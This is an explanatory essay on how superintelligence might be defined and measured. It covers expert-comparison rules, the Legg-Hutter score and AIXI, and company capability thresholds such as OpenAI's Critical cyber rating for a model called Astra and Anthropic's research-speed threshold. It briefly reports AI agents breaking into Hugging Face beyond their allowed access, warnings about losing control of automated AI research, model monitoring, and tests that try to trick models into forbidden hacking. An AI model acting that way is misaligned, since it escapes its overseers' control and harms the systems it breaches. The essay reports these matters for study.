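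Counting jobs works better than counting skills, because most jobs need several skills together. But the count leaves out everything people do in person, and the missing 5% of remote jobs could include some of the most important ones.

In the model, progress continues past ASI until AI capability levels off at "the limits of intelligence". The forecasters report that these limits slow progress somewhat but usually have no great effect on how long it takes to reach ASI, which suggests that in most simulations the limits are well above ASI. That is good evidence of what the forecasters mean by "superintelligence", but poor evidence of where the limits really are, because the forecasters say that many of the model's parameter values are intuitive guesses.

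### Twice as far on which scale?

A lead that is "twice as large" can be impossible or easy to achieve depending on how one measures it. Suppose a test has a maximum score of 100, the median professional scores 70 and the best human scores 95. The best human leads by 25 points, so an ASI would have to lead the best human by 50:

95 + 2 × (95 − 70) = 145.

The twofold rule would require a score of 145 on this 100-point test, so no system could satisfy it. A perfect score would exceed the best human's by 5 points, which is a fifth of the best human's own lead.

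The rule works on a rating scale with no maximum, like the Elo scale in chess. If the median professional is rated 2400 and the best human 2800, an ASI needs a rating of 2800 + 2 × 400 = 3600. Regan thinks 3500 to 4000 is a reasonable range for perfect play, and 3600 falls within it.

Performance on a task can have a limit even if the rating scale doesn't. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten argued that chess Elo ratings level off once there is nothing more to learn about the game. The choice of comparison group can also put the required rating above that level. If the rule used the average club player, rated about 1800, the best human's lead would be 1,000 points and an ASI would need 4800, which is above Regan's whole range. The AI Futures Project deals with differences between professions by imagining a standard population. Its "median professional" is the median of everyone who took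 the SAT, the American college entrance exam, if all of them had trained professionally for the task.

The test out of 100 need not be a dead end either, because a tester can express the same results as odds. The median professional has odds of 70 to 30 of getting a question right, or about 2.3 to 1. The best human has odds of 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, which is 8.14 times better. To lead by twice as much in these terms, an ASI has to improve on the best human by that factor two times over:

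19 × 8.14² ≈ 1,260.

Odds of 1,260 to 1 correspond to a score of about 99.92, so the threshold is now just under 100 instead of an impossible 145, although the results are the same. The Elo formula is also based on odds, and a factor of 8.14 in the odds corresponds to a difference of about 364 Elo points.

A tester could hardly confirm that a system had reached 99.92% accuracy. Such a system would make about one mistake in 1,260 questions, so it would usually get a perfect score on a 100-question test. But a system with 99.5% accuracy would also get a perfect score about 61% of the time. A single error in the answer key would, on average, lower the better system's score more than its own mistakes would.

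The same problem arises with research taste, because "twice the gap" could refer to a difference or a ratio. In August 2026 the project's forecasters estimated that the best researcher's taste was about four times the median researcher's, measured by the value of the experiments they choose. If the gap is a difference, the best researcher is 3 above a median of 1, and a superintelligent researcher would be 6 above the best, or 10 times the median. If the gap is a ratio, the best researcher is ahead by a factor of 4, and doubling the lead means squaring that factor, so a superintelligent researcher would be 16 times as good as the best, or 64 times the median.

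The project settles this for its own milestones by measuring in standard deviations. A forecaster finds the percentile p that the AI would reach within the relevant human population, and then converts it into a number of standard deviations above the median,

s = Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A Superintelligent AI Researcher is one for which

s_AI − s_top = 2 × (s_top − s_median).

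The median researcher is at zero, so the AI has to be three times as many standard deviations above the median as the top researcher. An advantage of using percentiles is that they depend only on how people rank, so they stay the same whether the tester counts points, odds or anything else that keeps people in the same order.

The difficulty is that the AI has to be far outside any existing population. Suppose the best researcher is one in a thousand, which is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median. The AI then has to be about 9.3 standard deviations above it, a level that roughly one person in 10²⁰ would reach. Finding that person would take more than ten billion planets with as many people as Earth. The forecasters know this and ask the reader to imagine drawing unlimited numbers of people from parallel Earths.

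But the result depends on the most extreme people on those Earths, whom nobody can observe. Readers of Astral Codex Ten also argued about standard deviations, using running speed as an example. If the average is 5 metres per second and the standard deviation is 1, someone 9 standard deviations above average runs at 14 metres per second. This is easy to calculate because speed has a unit. But if no human body could ever run that fast, a machine that did would beat 100% of the imaginary population, and the formula would put it infinitely far above average. If human research ability also has a hard maximum, any AI above it would satisfy the twofold rule, however small its real advantage. The rule is therefore demanding only if exceptional human ability becomes gradually rarer without reaching a hard maximum.

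*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* has the opposite problem on its ten scales for abilities such as planning and memory. The preprint converts a raw result r into a score between 0 and 1 using a lower anchor L, such as a strong current system, and an upper anchor U, which can be the performance of an expert team:

score = (r − L) / (U − L), cut off at 0 and 1.

If L is 40 and U, the expert team's result, is 80, a system that matches the team scores 1. A system with a raw result of 400 also scores 1, though it would have scored 9 without the cut-off at 1. With expert teams as the upper anchor, the scale can measure whether a system has matched them but not how far it exceeds them.

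### No control group

All these definitions are attractive because a tester could in principle check whether a system meets them. A chemist, a team of chemists and a machine can all work on the same problem, and a referee can compare the results. Limiting the experts to technology available at a fixed date also stops the bar from rising as people start to use better AI.

In practice nobody will run the full comparison. If each of 20,000 experts cost $200,000 a year, a ten-year control group would cost $40 billion for a single problem, and the result would take ten years to arrive. Cost becomes a problem at a much smaller scale. The research organisation METR measures AI by how long skilled people take to finish the same tasks. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, notes that building the tasks and paying people to do them gets exponentially more expensive as the tasks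 get longer. He also thinks that the people who did METR's longer tasks tended to be more skilled, which makes the comparison less clear. Genewein and colleagues say that measuring general intelligence above the human level with any finite, practical benchmark is an unsolved problem.

The closest thing to a control group is the record of problems that research fields have failed to solve. If many specialists have worked on a problem for decades and a machine solves it, the machine has probably beaten them on that problem. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof, found with AI, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It shows that a solution can break down in finite time when an outside force is added to the equations. The proof is impressive evidence of mathematical ability, but no field had put tens of thousands of coordinated experts on that question for ten years,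 and solving it is little evidence that the same system could run a company.

Uneven abilities are a problem for any definition that requires breadth. Genewein and colleagues expect the Legg-Hutter score to rise smoothly as an ideal algorithm gets more computing power, but they accept that real systems may be far ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others. If an ASI has to beat expert groups at almost everything, its weakest abilities determine when a system counts as one. A system could transform mathematics and programming years before it met that standard.

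The Kardashev-style preprint combines its ten scores with a weighted geometric mean, which lowers the total more for a weak score than an ordinary average would. With equal weights, a system that scores 1 on nine scales and 0.1 on the tenth gets 0.1^(1/10), or about 0.79, instead of 0.91. If the tenth score is 0, the total is 0. That is reasonable for a planner with no memory. But physical ability is one of the ten scales, so a system with no robot body could also get zero, and somebody still has to decide which weaknesses matter.

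The multipliers are also choices, since no natural boundary places the start of superintelligence at a twofold lead, a tenfold speed or a ten-year project. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge this. They treat intelligence as a continuum that ends in Universal AI, the theoretical maximum, and they need only a large gap between AGI and ASI to study how one might lead to the other. Legislators, however, need a threshold that a court can identify.

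How much the exact multiplier matters depends on how fast AI improves. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, another of the AI Futures forecasters, gave a 30% chance that ASI would follow within a year of the Automated Coder, and a 60% chance that it would follow within three years. If progress is that quick, requiring a threefold lead instead of the project's twofold one might delay the milestone by only months. But in some of the project's simulations the acceleration fades, and AI reaches ASI only after developers have added much more computing power. In that case a system could outperform every human expert for years before it meets the twofold bar.

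## Definitions set by the theoretical maximum

The further a machine gets ahead of people, the harder it is to measure its ability by comparing it with theirs, because nobody can assemble a suitable group of people for the comparison. Some researchers instead describe the best agent that could exist in principle and measure every other agent, human or machine, against it.

An IQ score only ranks a person within a group of people. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter argued that such a ranking doesn't suit machines, because some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the average would shift as technology improved. They wanted an absolute scale, so they wrote a formula for the ability to achieve goals in many different environments, which they identified as the common core of definitions from psychologists and AI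 researchers.

### The Legg-Hutter score

In this framework, an environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards. A reward is a number that reflects how well the agent is doing, and the agent receives it much as a dog gets a treat for doing the right trick. Rewards don't require a shared language, so the same measure can apply to a dog, a chess program or a person pushing buttons.

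The score is a weighted sum of the agent's results in every environment μ in a set E:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The symbols have these meanings:

- *π* (pi) is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- *μ* (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
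- *V(π, μ)* is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- *K(μ)* is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference machine. A reference machine is an idealised computer that can run any program.
- *2^(−K(μ))* is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of program.
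- *Υ(π)* (upsilon) is the agent's score.

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and zero and two heads a quarter of the time each, so the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the prizes shrink from round to round so that they total at most 1, this policy has V = 0.5, and no agent can expect more, however intelligent it is.

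The formula needs unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments, and infinitely many equal weights can't add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, but its next value is 58, which an intelligence test would mark as wrong. The unequal weights also address the objection based on the "no free lunch" theorem. That theorem shows that no method beats any other on average, but it assumes that all possible problems count equally.

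The score strongly favours breadth. Deep Blue would earn a very high reward in the chess environment, but that single environment has a small weight and Deep Blue can't do anything else. It would score lower than a crude program that records which actions have led to reward after which observations, because that program could pick up simple patterns in a huge number of environments.

### How AIXI predicts and plans

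AIXI, an agent Hutter defined in 2000, has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. The theory around it is called Universal AI.

AIXI isn't told which environment it is in, so it starts with every program that could be producing its observations and gives shorter programs more weight. As *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains, AIXI learns by eliminating programs that contradict what has happened so far. It then looks ahead through the possible sequences of actions and responses, averages the rewards the surviving programs predict, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

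Suppose only three programs are possible, with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and the first observation rules out the first program. The second is still twice as likely as the third, so their probabilities are now 2/3 and 1/3. Going left pays 0.3 if the second program is the true one and 0.9 if the third is. Going right pays 0.6 or nothing. The expected rewards are

left: 2/3 × 0.3 + 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.5
right: 2/3 × 0.6 + 1/3 × 0 = 0.4,

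so AIXI goes left, although the likelier program favours going right. Now suppose AIXI can first pay 0.05 to find out which program is true. It could then always choose the better direction, and its expected reward would be 2/3 × 0.6 + 1/3 × 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.65. AIXI therefore pays for the information. It explores whenever exploring is worth the cost, and it needs no separate rule for curiosity.

AIXI is the best agent on average, but it can do badly in a particular environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Answering "Yes" wins each of the first twelve notes, so an intelligent player will have learned to say "Yes" by the thirteenth, but the questioner shoots anyone who says "Yes" to that one. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say "No" and survive.

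Legg and Hutter's 2007 paper reserves the term "super intelligent" for AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on their measure of intelligence. The paper describes a series of example agents, beginning with one that acts at random. It calls an agent "very intelligent" if it does well in simple environments and reasonably well in complex ones. The paper doesn't say where humans would rank, but Legg and Hutter suggest that people might not score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for signals from human senses.

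### Changing the reference machine

Program lengths depend on the reference machine, so the weights do too. Suppose there are only three environments and two agents:

| Environment | Weight | Reversed weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Second | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Third | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

With the first set of weights, agent A narrowly wins:

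A: 1/2 × 1.0 + 1/4 × 0.5 + 1/8 × 0.2 = 0.65
B: 1/2 × 0.6 + 1/4 × 0.9 + 1/8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.64.

With the reversed weights, B scores 0.75 and A scores 0.35, although neither agent has changed. The shortest programs for the three environments are 1, 2 and 3 bits long on the first machine and 3, 2 and 1 bits long on the second, so no environment's complexity changes by more than two bits.

Switching reference machines changes an environment's complexity by at most the length of a translator that lets one machine run the other's programs. For reasonable machines, the translator is short. But complexity is an exponent in the formula, so even a 20-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to about a million. Legg and Hutter accepted that a new reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines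 were simple.

If one agent did better than another in all three environments, it would rank higher whatever the weights were. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that no agent, however capable, has this advantage over another across all computable environments. For any two agents that sometimes act differently, there is an environment that leads up to the point where they first do so, then gives the first agent full reward forever and the second agent nothing. Another environment does the reverse. Every agent is therefore the best choice for some environment, and any ranking depends on the weights.

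Leike and Hutter also showed how far a bad choice of weights can distort the result. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, they build a reference machine that puts most of the weight on one environment. That environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. On such a machine, doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

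An AIXI agent that uses this machine for its own predictions will also do nothing, unless it expects almost no reward from continuing to do nothing. It can't discover its mistake, because the punishing environment looks exactly like a normal one until the agent deviates. Leike and Hutter describe a policy that predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the others wrong. If AIXI starts with this kind of bias towards that policy, it will be right a third of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

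Pure prediction doesn't have this weakness. The same weights give an ideal predictor, called Solomonoff induction. If a 100-bit program generates a sequence of ones and zeros, the predictor makes at most about 100 mistakes, however long the sequence is. A different reference machine adds only a fixed number of mistakes, because the predictor receives the whole sequence whatever it predicts. But an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so a bad starting assumption can prevent it from ever collecting the evidence against that assumption.

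Leike and Hutter agree that such a contrived machine is unnatural, but there is no accepted test of which machines are natural. They report that Markus Müller tried to single out natural machines by how easily machines simulate one another, and found that the calculation has no stable answer. A tester could instead require short translators to and from some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard. The requirement also might not exclude the rigged machines, because one that brings the chosen policy to within about a thousandth of the top score needs only about 10 extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs.

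Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective" without a natural reference machine. This is a worse problem for a definition of superintelligence than an occasional wrong ranking, because each reference machine has its own highest score and its own AIXI. "Near the maximum" therefore has no meaning until someone chooses a machine.

### Why nothing real reaches the top

Even with an agreed reference machine, no physical system could be AIXI. To find the shortest program that describes an environment, a computer would have to rule out every shorter one. Some of those programs never stop, and the halting problem means no general method can tell which. Kolmogorov complexity is therefore incomputable, and so is AIXI. Legg and Hutter add that even if a computer could calculate the complexities, working out the best plan over all possible futures would be practically impossible.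 A program can approximate AIXI's choices more and more closely, but nobody can tell in general when it has reached the right one.

In principle, a computable agent can get arbitrarily close to the highest score. Leike and Hutter's proof uses a look-up table that stores what AIXI would do at each of its first k steps. If k is large enough, the rewards after that are too small to matter. But someone would need to know AIXI's choices to fill in the table, and the table would be enormous. With ten possible observations at each step, a table for 100 steps needs more than 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

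Legg and Hutter would count such a table as extremely intelligent, because their score depends only on results. They argue that nobody would call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. They treat efficiency as an important but separate matter. This keeps the definition simple, but it means the maximum score is the maximum for agents with unlimited computing power. The best agent that can run on a given computer might work in a completely different way.

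So if superintelligence means having the highest possible score, nothing that anyone can build will qualify. If it means coming within some small distance of that score, any computable agent, even one that does nothing, qualifies on some reference machine.

Legg and Hutter no longer define superintelligence by the theoretical maximum in Google DeepMind's 2026 report on the path from AGI to ASI, which they co-wrote with Genewein and colleagues. The report distinguishes ASI from Universal AI, an endpoint that increasingly powerful ASIs could approach, and doesn't use the Legg-Hutter score literally to decide where AGI or ASI begins.

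They also warn against comparing AIXI directly with a trained model, because AIXI is a learning method that begins without any data. A current language model would easily beat a newly started AIXI on a history exam, because the model has read millions of pages of history. In a fair comparison, AIXI would first receive the model's training data. Even then, a more specialised learning method might win on a particular set of tests, but AIXI would eventually overtake it as the set grew broader.

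### Limited only by physics

In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson define superintelligence as something with "arbitrarily high cognitive ability", or with an arbitrarily large amount of computing power and memory, that still has to obey the laws of physics. They accept that other writers use weaker definitions.

They chose the strongest definition because they wanted to find out what no intelligence can do. Any limit on the strongest possible system also applies to every weaker one. For example, they argue that no system can forecast the weather in detail beyond a certain point, because the weather is chaotic. If they are right, we can conclude that a system slightly smarter than people can't do it either, without working out exactly how capable that system is.

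This reasoning works even if nobody could ever build such a system, because a limit proved for a stronger imaginary system applies to more real ones. But a real system may be unable to do things that the best possible system can do. Knowing that perfect play in chess is possible, for example, doesn't help predict how well a particular program will play.

AIXI is a different kind of idealisation. It has unlimited computing power, which physics rules out, but it begins with no knowledge of the world beyond a preference for simple explanations. Heninger and Johnson's system has to obey physics, but it could know everything that measurement allows. A limit on one may therefore not apply to the other. For example, a problem that needs more computing than any physical machine could do might stop Heninger and Johnson's system but not AIXI.

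Heninger and Johnson also question the common assumption that there is "ample headroom" above human ability. A commenter objected that headroom is a separate issue from omniscience. The commenter imagines an AI that imitates 10 trillion unusually smart and conscientious people working together at 100 times human speed. That AI would not be omniscient, but each year it would do a quadrillion person-years of work, 125,000 times as much as eight billion people could. The objection is right about superintelligence in general, because a proof that some tasks are impossible for everyone limits a superintelligence's advantage only on those tasks.

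Other writers make the opposite mistake and assume that AI systems that keep improving themselves would stop only at the limits of intelligence. They sometimes go on to model the resulting system as omniscient or perfectly rational. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) criticises this assumption, arguing that the improvement could level off well below the limits and that different intelligence explosions need not all end at the same level. A model of a perfectly rational agent could then give wrong predictions about the real system.

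### What an upper bound is good for

The theoretical maximum is more useful as an upper bound on ASI than as a definition of it. Genewein and colleagues describe two ways to reduce uncertainty about ASI. Forecasters can extrapolate up from current systems, but ASI may be very different from these extrapolations. They can also work down from the theoretical maximum, which doesn't depend on current technology.

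The clearest upper bound is on learning from data. Averaged over all computable environments with the chosen weights, no learner makes fewer prediction errors than Solomonoff induction, the predictor inside AIXI. A superintelligence would therefore still need evidence. If the coins in Legg and Hutter's game had an unknown bias, even AIXI would need to watch some tosses before it could exploit it. Similarly, a superintelligence couldn't work out a patient's blood type from their name.

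AIXI may also offer some guidance on how to build capable systems, because it separates prediction from planning. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large model to predict internet text is a limited approximation of the predictive part, and that software that lets the model search and plan could supply the planning part. They argue that there may therefore be no fundamental theoretical barrier between current methods and ASI, but call this argument incomplete and inconclusive. They also compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which explains engines but doesn't specify how to build one.

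### Averaging over every possible world

A critic might object that people care about one world, while the Legg-Hutter score covers all computable ones. The objection is stronger because the score gives complex worlds very little weight. Suppose the shortest program that realistically simulates running a company, with staff, customers and competitors, is at least 1,000 bits long. The simulation's weight is then at most 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301), so even perfect performance in it adds practically nothing to the score. An agent could outscore a brilliant manager by being slightly better at very simple puzzles.

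A defender can answer that the two abilities aren't independent, because anything that learns well enough to approach the highest score has to find patterns of every kind, including those in companies. This is plausible for an agent very close to AIXI, but much less so for the systems in between, which are the ones people need to classify.

A better approach is to measure agents after they have seen a lot of data from our world. That data will have ruled out most of the programs that describe other worlds, and the remaining programs will fit what people have observed. Genewein and colleagues would in effect compare AIXI with a trained model this way. The score then measures something closer to what people care about, but it depends on which data the tester chooses.

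Genewein and colleagues also consider limiting the score to tasks of current and future human interest. They point out that a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, and that any restriction requires extra assumptions about which worlds matter. Somebody would also have to list the tasks, which again requires deciding what "virtually all tasks" means.

### An ideal agent outside its own world

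AIXI considers only environments that a computer program can describe. AIXI is itself incomputable, so this excludes any world that contains AIXI, and the proofs that it is optimal don't apply in such a world.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, and nothing that happens in the game can change how the player thinks. A real AI runs on a computer in the world it acts on, so somebody can cut its power or alter its program. AIXI's theory cannot represent such an event as a change to AIXI itself.

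I. J. Good's idea was that superintelligence could come from machines that design better machines. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), real agents are smaller than their environment and made of similar parts, and they can improve themselves because they are made of parts. AIXI, the theoretical maximum of intelligence, has no parts that it could redesign, so the theory can't describe an AI that approaches that maximum by rewriting its own program.

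The simplest repair is to have AIXI predict its own actions in the same way as everything else. Wyeth and Hutter found that this can fail even in a trivial environment that just repeats the agent's last action. If the sequence of actions is chosen adversarially, the predictions never become reliable. A small mathematical correction fixes the problem for environments without randomness, but they don't know whether a similar result holds when there is randomness, or whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence by itself.

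Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of an approach called reflective AIXI. It gives the programs on AIXI's list access to an "oracle", a hypothetical device that answers certain questions about what such programs will do, so the list can include worlds that contain the agent itself. Reflective AIXI is easier for a computer to approximate than the original, but it still assumes unlimited computing power, and they say it is unclear how it would deal with repeated self-improvement.

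*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed version. Its agent predicts its own actions along with everything else, and it can reason correctly about other agents of the same kind. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The ideal agent of classical game theory would defect even against an identical copy of itself, because it treats its choice as separate from the rest of the world. The agent in the paper takes into account that its copy will almost certainly make the same choice, so it cooperates and gets a better result.

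Philosophers still disagree about which choice is rational, so even people who agree on a reference machine may disagree about what an agent at the upper limit of intelligence would do.

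## Naming dangerous capabilities in place of a definition

A regulator deciding whether a new model needs extra safeguards can't assemble thousands of experts with the tools of 2010 or work out how far the model is from AIXI. Some writers and the largest AI companies avoid both problems by setting general intelligence aside. They name particular dangerous capabilities and check whether an AI system has them.

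### Three abilities to watch

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, makes the clearest case for this approach. They think AGI is a bad trigger for policy because AI systems don't acquire human abilities all at once. Models in 2024 could solve hard physics problems but miscounted the letters in "strawberry". A later system might automate much of the economy and still be unable to fold clothes. Anyone who required AGI to have every human skill would not count that system as AGI, even if it already threatened national security.

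They would rather tie policy to three abilities:

- highly sophisticated cyberattacks
- virology at the level of an expert
- AI research and development with no human involvement

Their example for virology is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000 despite its limited expertise. A similar group with an expert virologist to consult might make a pathogen that spreads by itself. A cyberattacker needs only one flaw that the defenders have missed, and the operators of power grids and water plants sometimes leave known flaws unfixed for years. For AI research, they imagine 10,000 copies of a first-rate AI researcher, each working at 100 times human pace. Even if the copies made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year, and they think people would probably lose control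 of it.

Hendrycks and colleagues still find the word "superintelligence" useful. They use it to mean a system vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks, and they expect that if such a system emerges, it will come from automated AI research. So the research ability is on the list partly as an early warning of superintelligence. The other two abilities would be dangerous even in a system that was useless at everything else.

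### High and Critical at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a set of company rules built on a similar list. OpenAI tracks three areas and sets two thresholds in each. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" if it brings a kind of threat with no real precedent. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the cyber row below, a "zero-day" is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about yet.

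| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole making of a biological threat with no human stepping in |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems and builds working attacks on them unaided, or invents and runs new attacks given only a general goal |
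| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or for several months delivers each generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

The dates do the same job as the 2010 cut-off in the Google DeepMind definition of ASI. In biology, the question is how far a model raises a novice's chance of success:

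uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with the tools of 2021).

OpenAI gives no figure for how much help counts as "meaningful". If the chance rises from 1% to 2%, for example, it has doubled but grown by only one percentage point.

OpenAI gathers two kinds of evidence. The first is automated tests, with scores fixed in advance that indicate a model may have crossed a threshold. OpenAI runs them on a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available tools, because a determined attacker would look for the strongest version. The second is slower investigations, including laboratory studies and attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model. A staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group, judges all the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on a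 model's ability, since users keep finding better ways to draw it out.

A High rating in biology or cybersecurity requires OpenAI to have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model, as well as security strong enough to protect the model itself. A Critical rating in any area requires safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. Until the company has specified what would meet the Critical standard, it must "halt further development".

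### The first Critical model

In July 2025, OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, High for biological risk. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that rating in December, along with OpenAI's warning about hacking by its new models. GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and a successor scored 76% in November. By February 2026, OpenAI was also treating a model as High in cybersecurity.

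The Critical level came six months later. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that level for its upcoming model, Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra had reached it.

Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by a wide margin on the second test and found two previously unreported flaws in the process. In trials led by experts, it attacked a hardened browser so that opening a file was enough to let it run commands on the computer. It also gained full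 control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

This is strong evidence that Astra can find and use unknown flaws by itself. But the threshold requires flaws of all severities in "many" critical systems, and OpenAI's published examples are mainly a browser and an operating system. OpenAI had to judge whether these were enough and decided that they were, which was the more burdensome conclusion for the company. That is some evidence against the view that companies always interpret their own rules leniently.

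After the first warning about Astra, and a July break-in by other OpenAI agents at the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held its largest planned run until 28 August. It also extended its monitoring of models at work, which used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, along with its *Safety overview* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers had access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. Astra refused 91.5% of OpenAI's own test requests designed to trick a model into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI adds further filters because about one in twelve requests still got through.

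Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reported on 27 October, eight weeks after Astra's designation, that Terra, a much cheaper model, had also reached the Critical level. OpenAI offered Terra to all its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users, with the protections it had built for Astra, and suggested using it to copy invoices into accounting software. Terra also fails about half the tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. This is the unevenness Hendrycks and colleagues had in mind, and it means a test of general ability could easily have missed a model that OpenAI considers able to break into hardened systems.

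### Twice the pace at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a *Responsible Scaling Policy* since September 2023. In early versions, a model that passed a capability threshold needed a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. The May 2025 version let the company deploy a model beyond the existing threshold once it had put the third level of safeguards in place and checked that the model didn't need more. That month, Anthropic applied those safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has sections on revised thresholds for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons and for the automation of AI research.

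AI meets the research threshold if it has doubled the rate of progress in AI, so that two years' worth of progress happens in one. Progress in AI usually multiplies, so if effective compute normally grew tenfold a year, doubling the pace would make it grow a hundredfold in a year, not twentyfold. Anthropic (2026) published a clearer definition in April, after readers pointed out that the wording was ambiguous.

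Estimates of the speed-up rose during the autumn. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety document published with the model in September) put it at 1.5 times or more. The research organisation METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and reported on 5 November. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

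If the models used to gain 10 points a year on the index, they now gain about 19, and anything from 15 to 28 would fit the data. Doubling would mean 20, so the measurement can't settle whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. The same recent pace would also look faster if the baseline were a slower period. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, compared the report with Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

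Anthropic then gave two answers, both quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it said it didn't think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 10 November, before its sale of shares, Anthropic said that the company had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build.

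Zinner points out that both can be true, because one statement is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going. A laboratory's pace of research depends on its staff, chips and unreleased models together, so the pace can double without any one model being the cause.

Deciding by forecast makes sense because a doubling shows up in the data only after months of faster progress, by which time the safeguards are late. Anthropic admitted in an earlier filing that it had not always noticed such accelerations promptly, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. But a forecast gives Anthropic more discretion than a measurement does, and outsiders can check less of it. Anthropic removed a good deal from METR's published report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this by saying the details would show competitors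 how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

OpenAI's Critical threshold for the same danger is much higher, requiring a fivefold speed-up, so that a generation of models that once took 20 weeks would take about 4. At METR's figure of 1.9 times, it would take about 10 and a half weeks. A company could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold while still being far from OpenAI's. Both thresholds concern the pace of AI progress, rather than how productive individual researchers feel. Anthropic staff who used its best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive with AI as without it, while the company's progress had not quite doubled.

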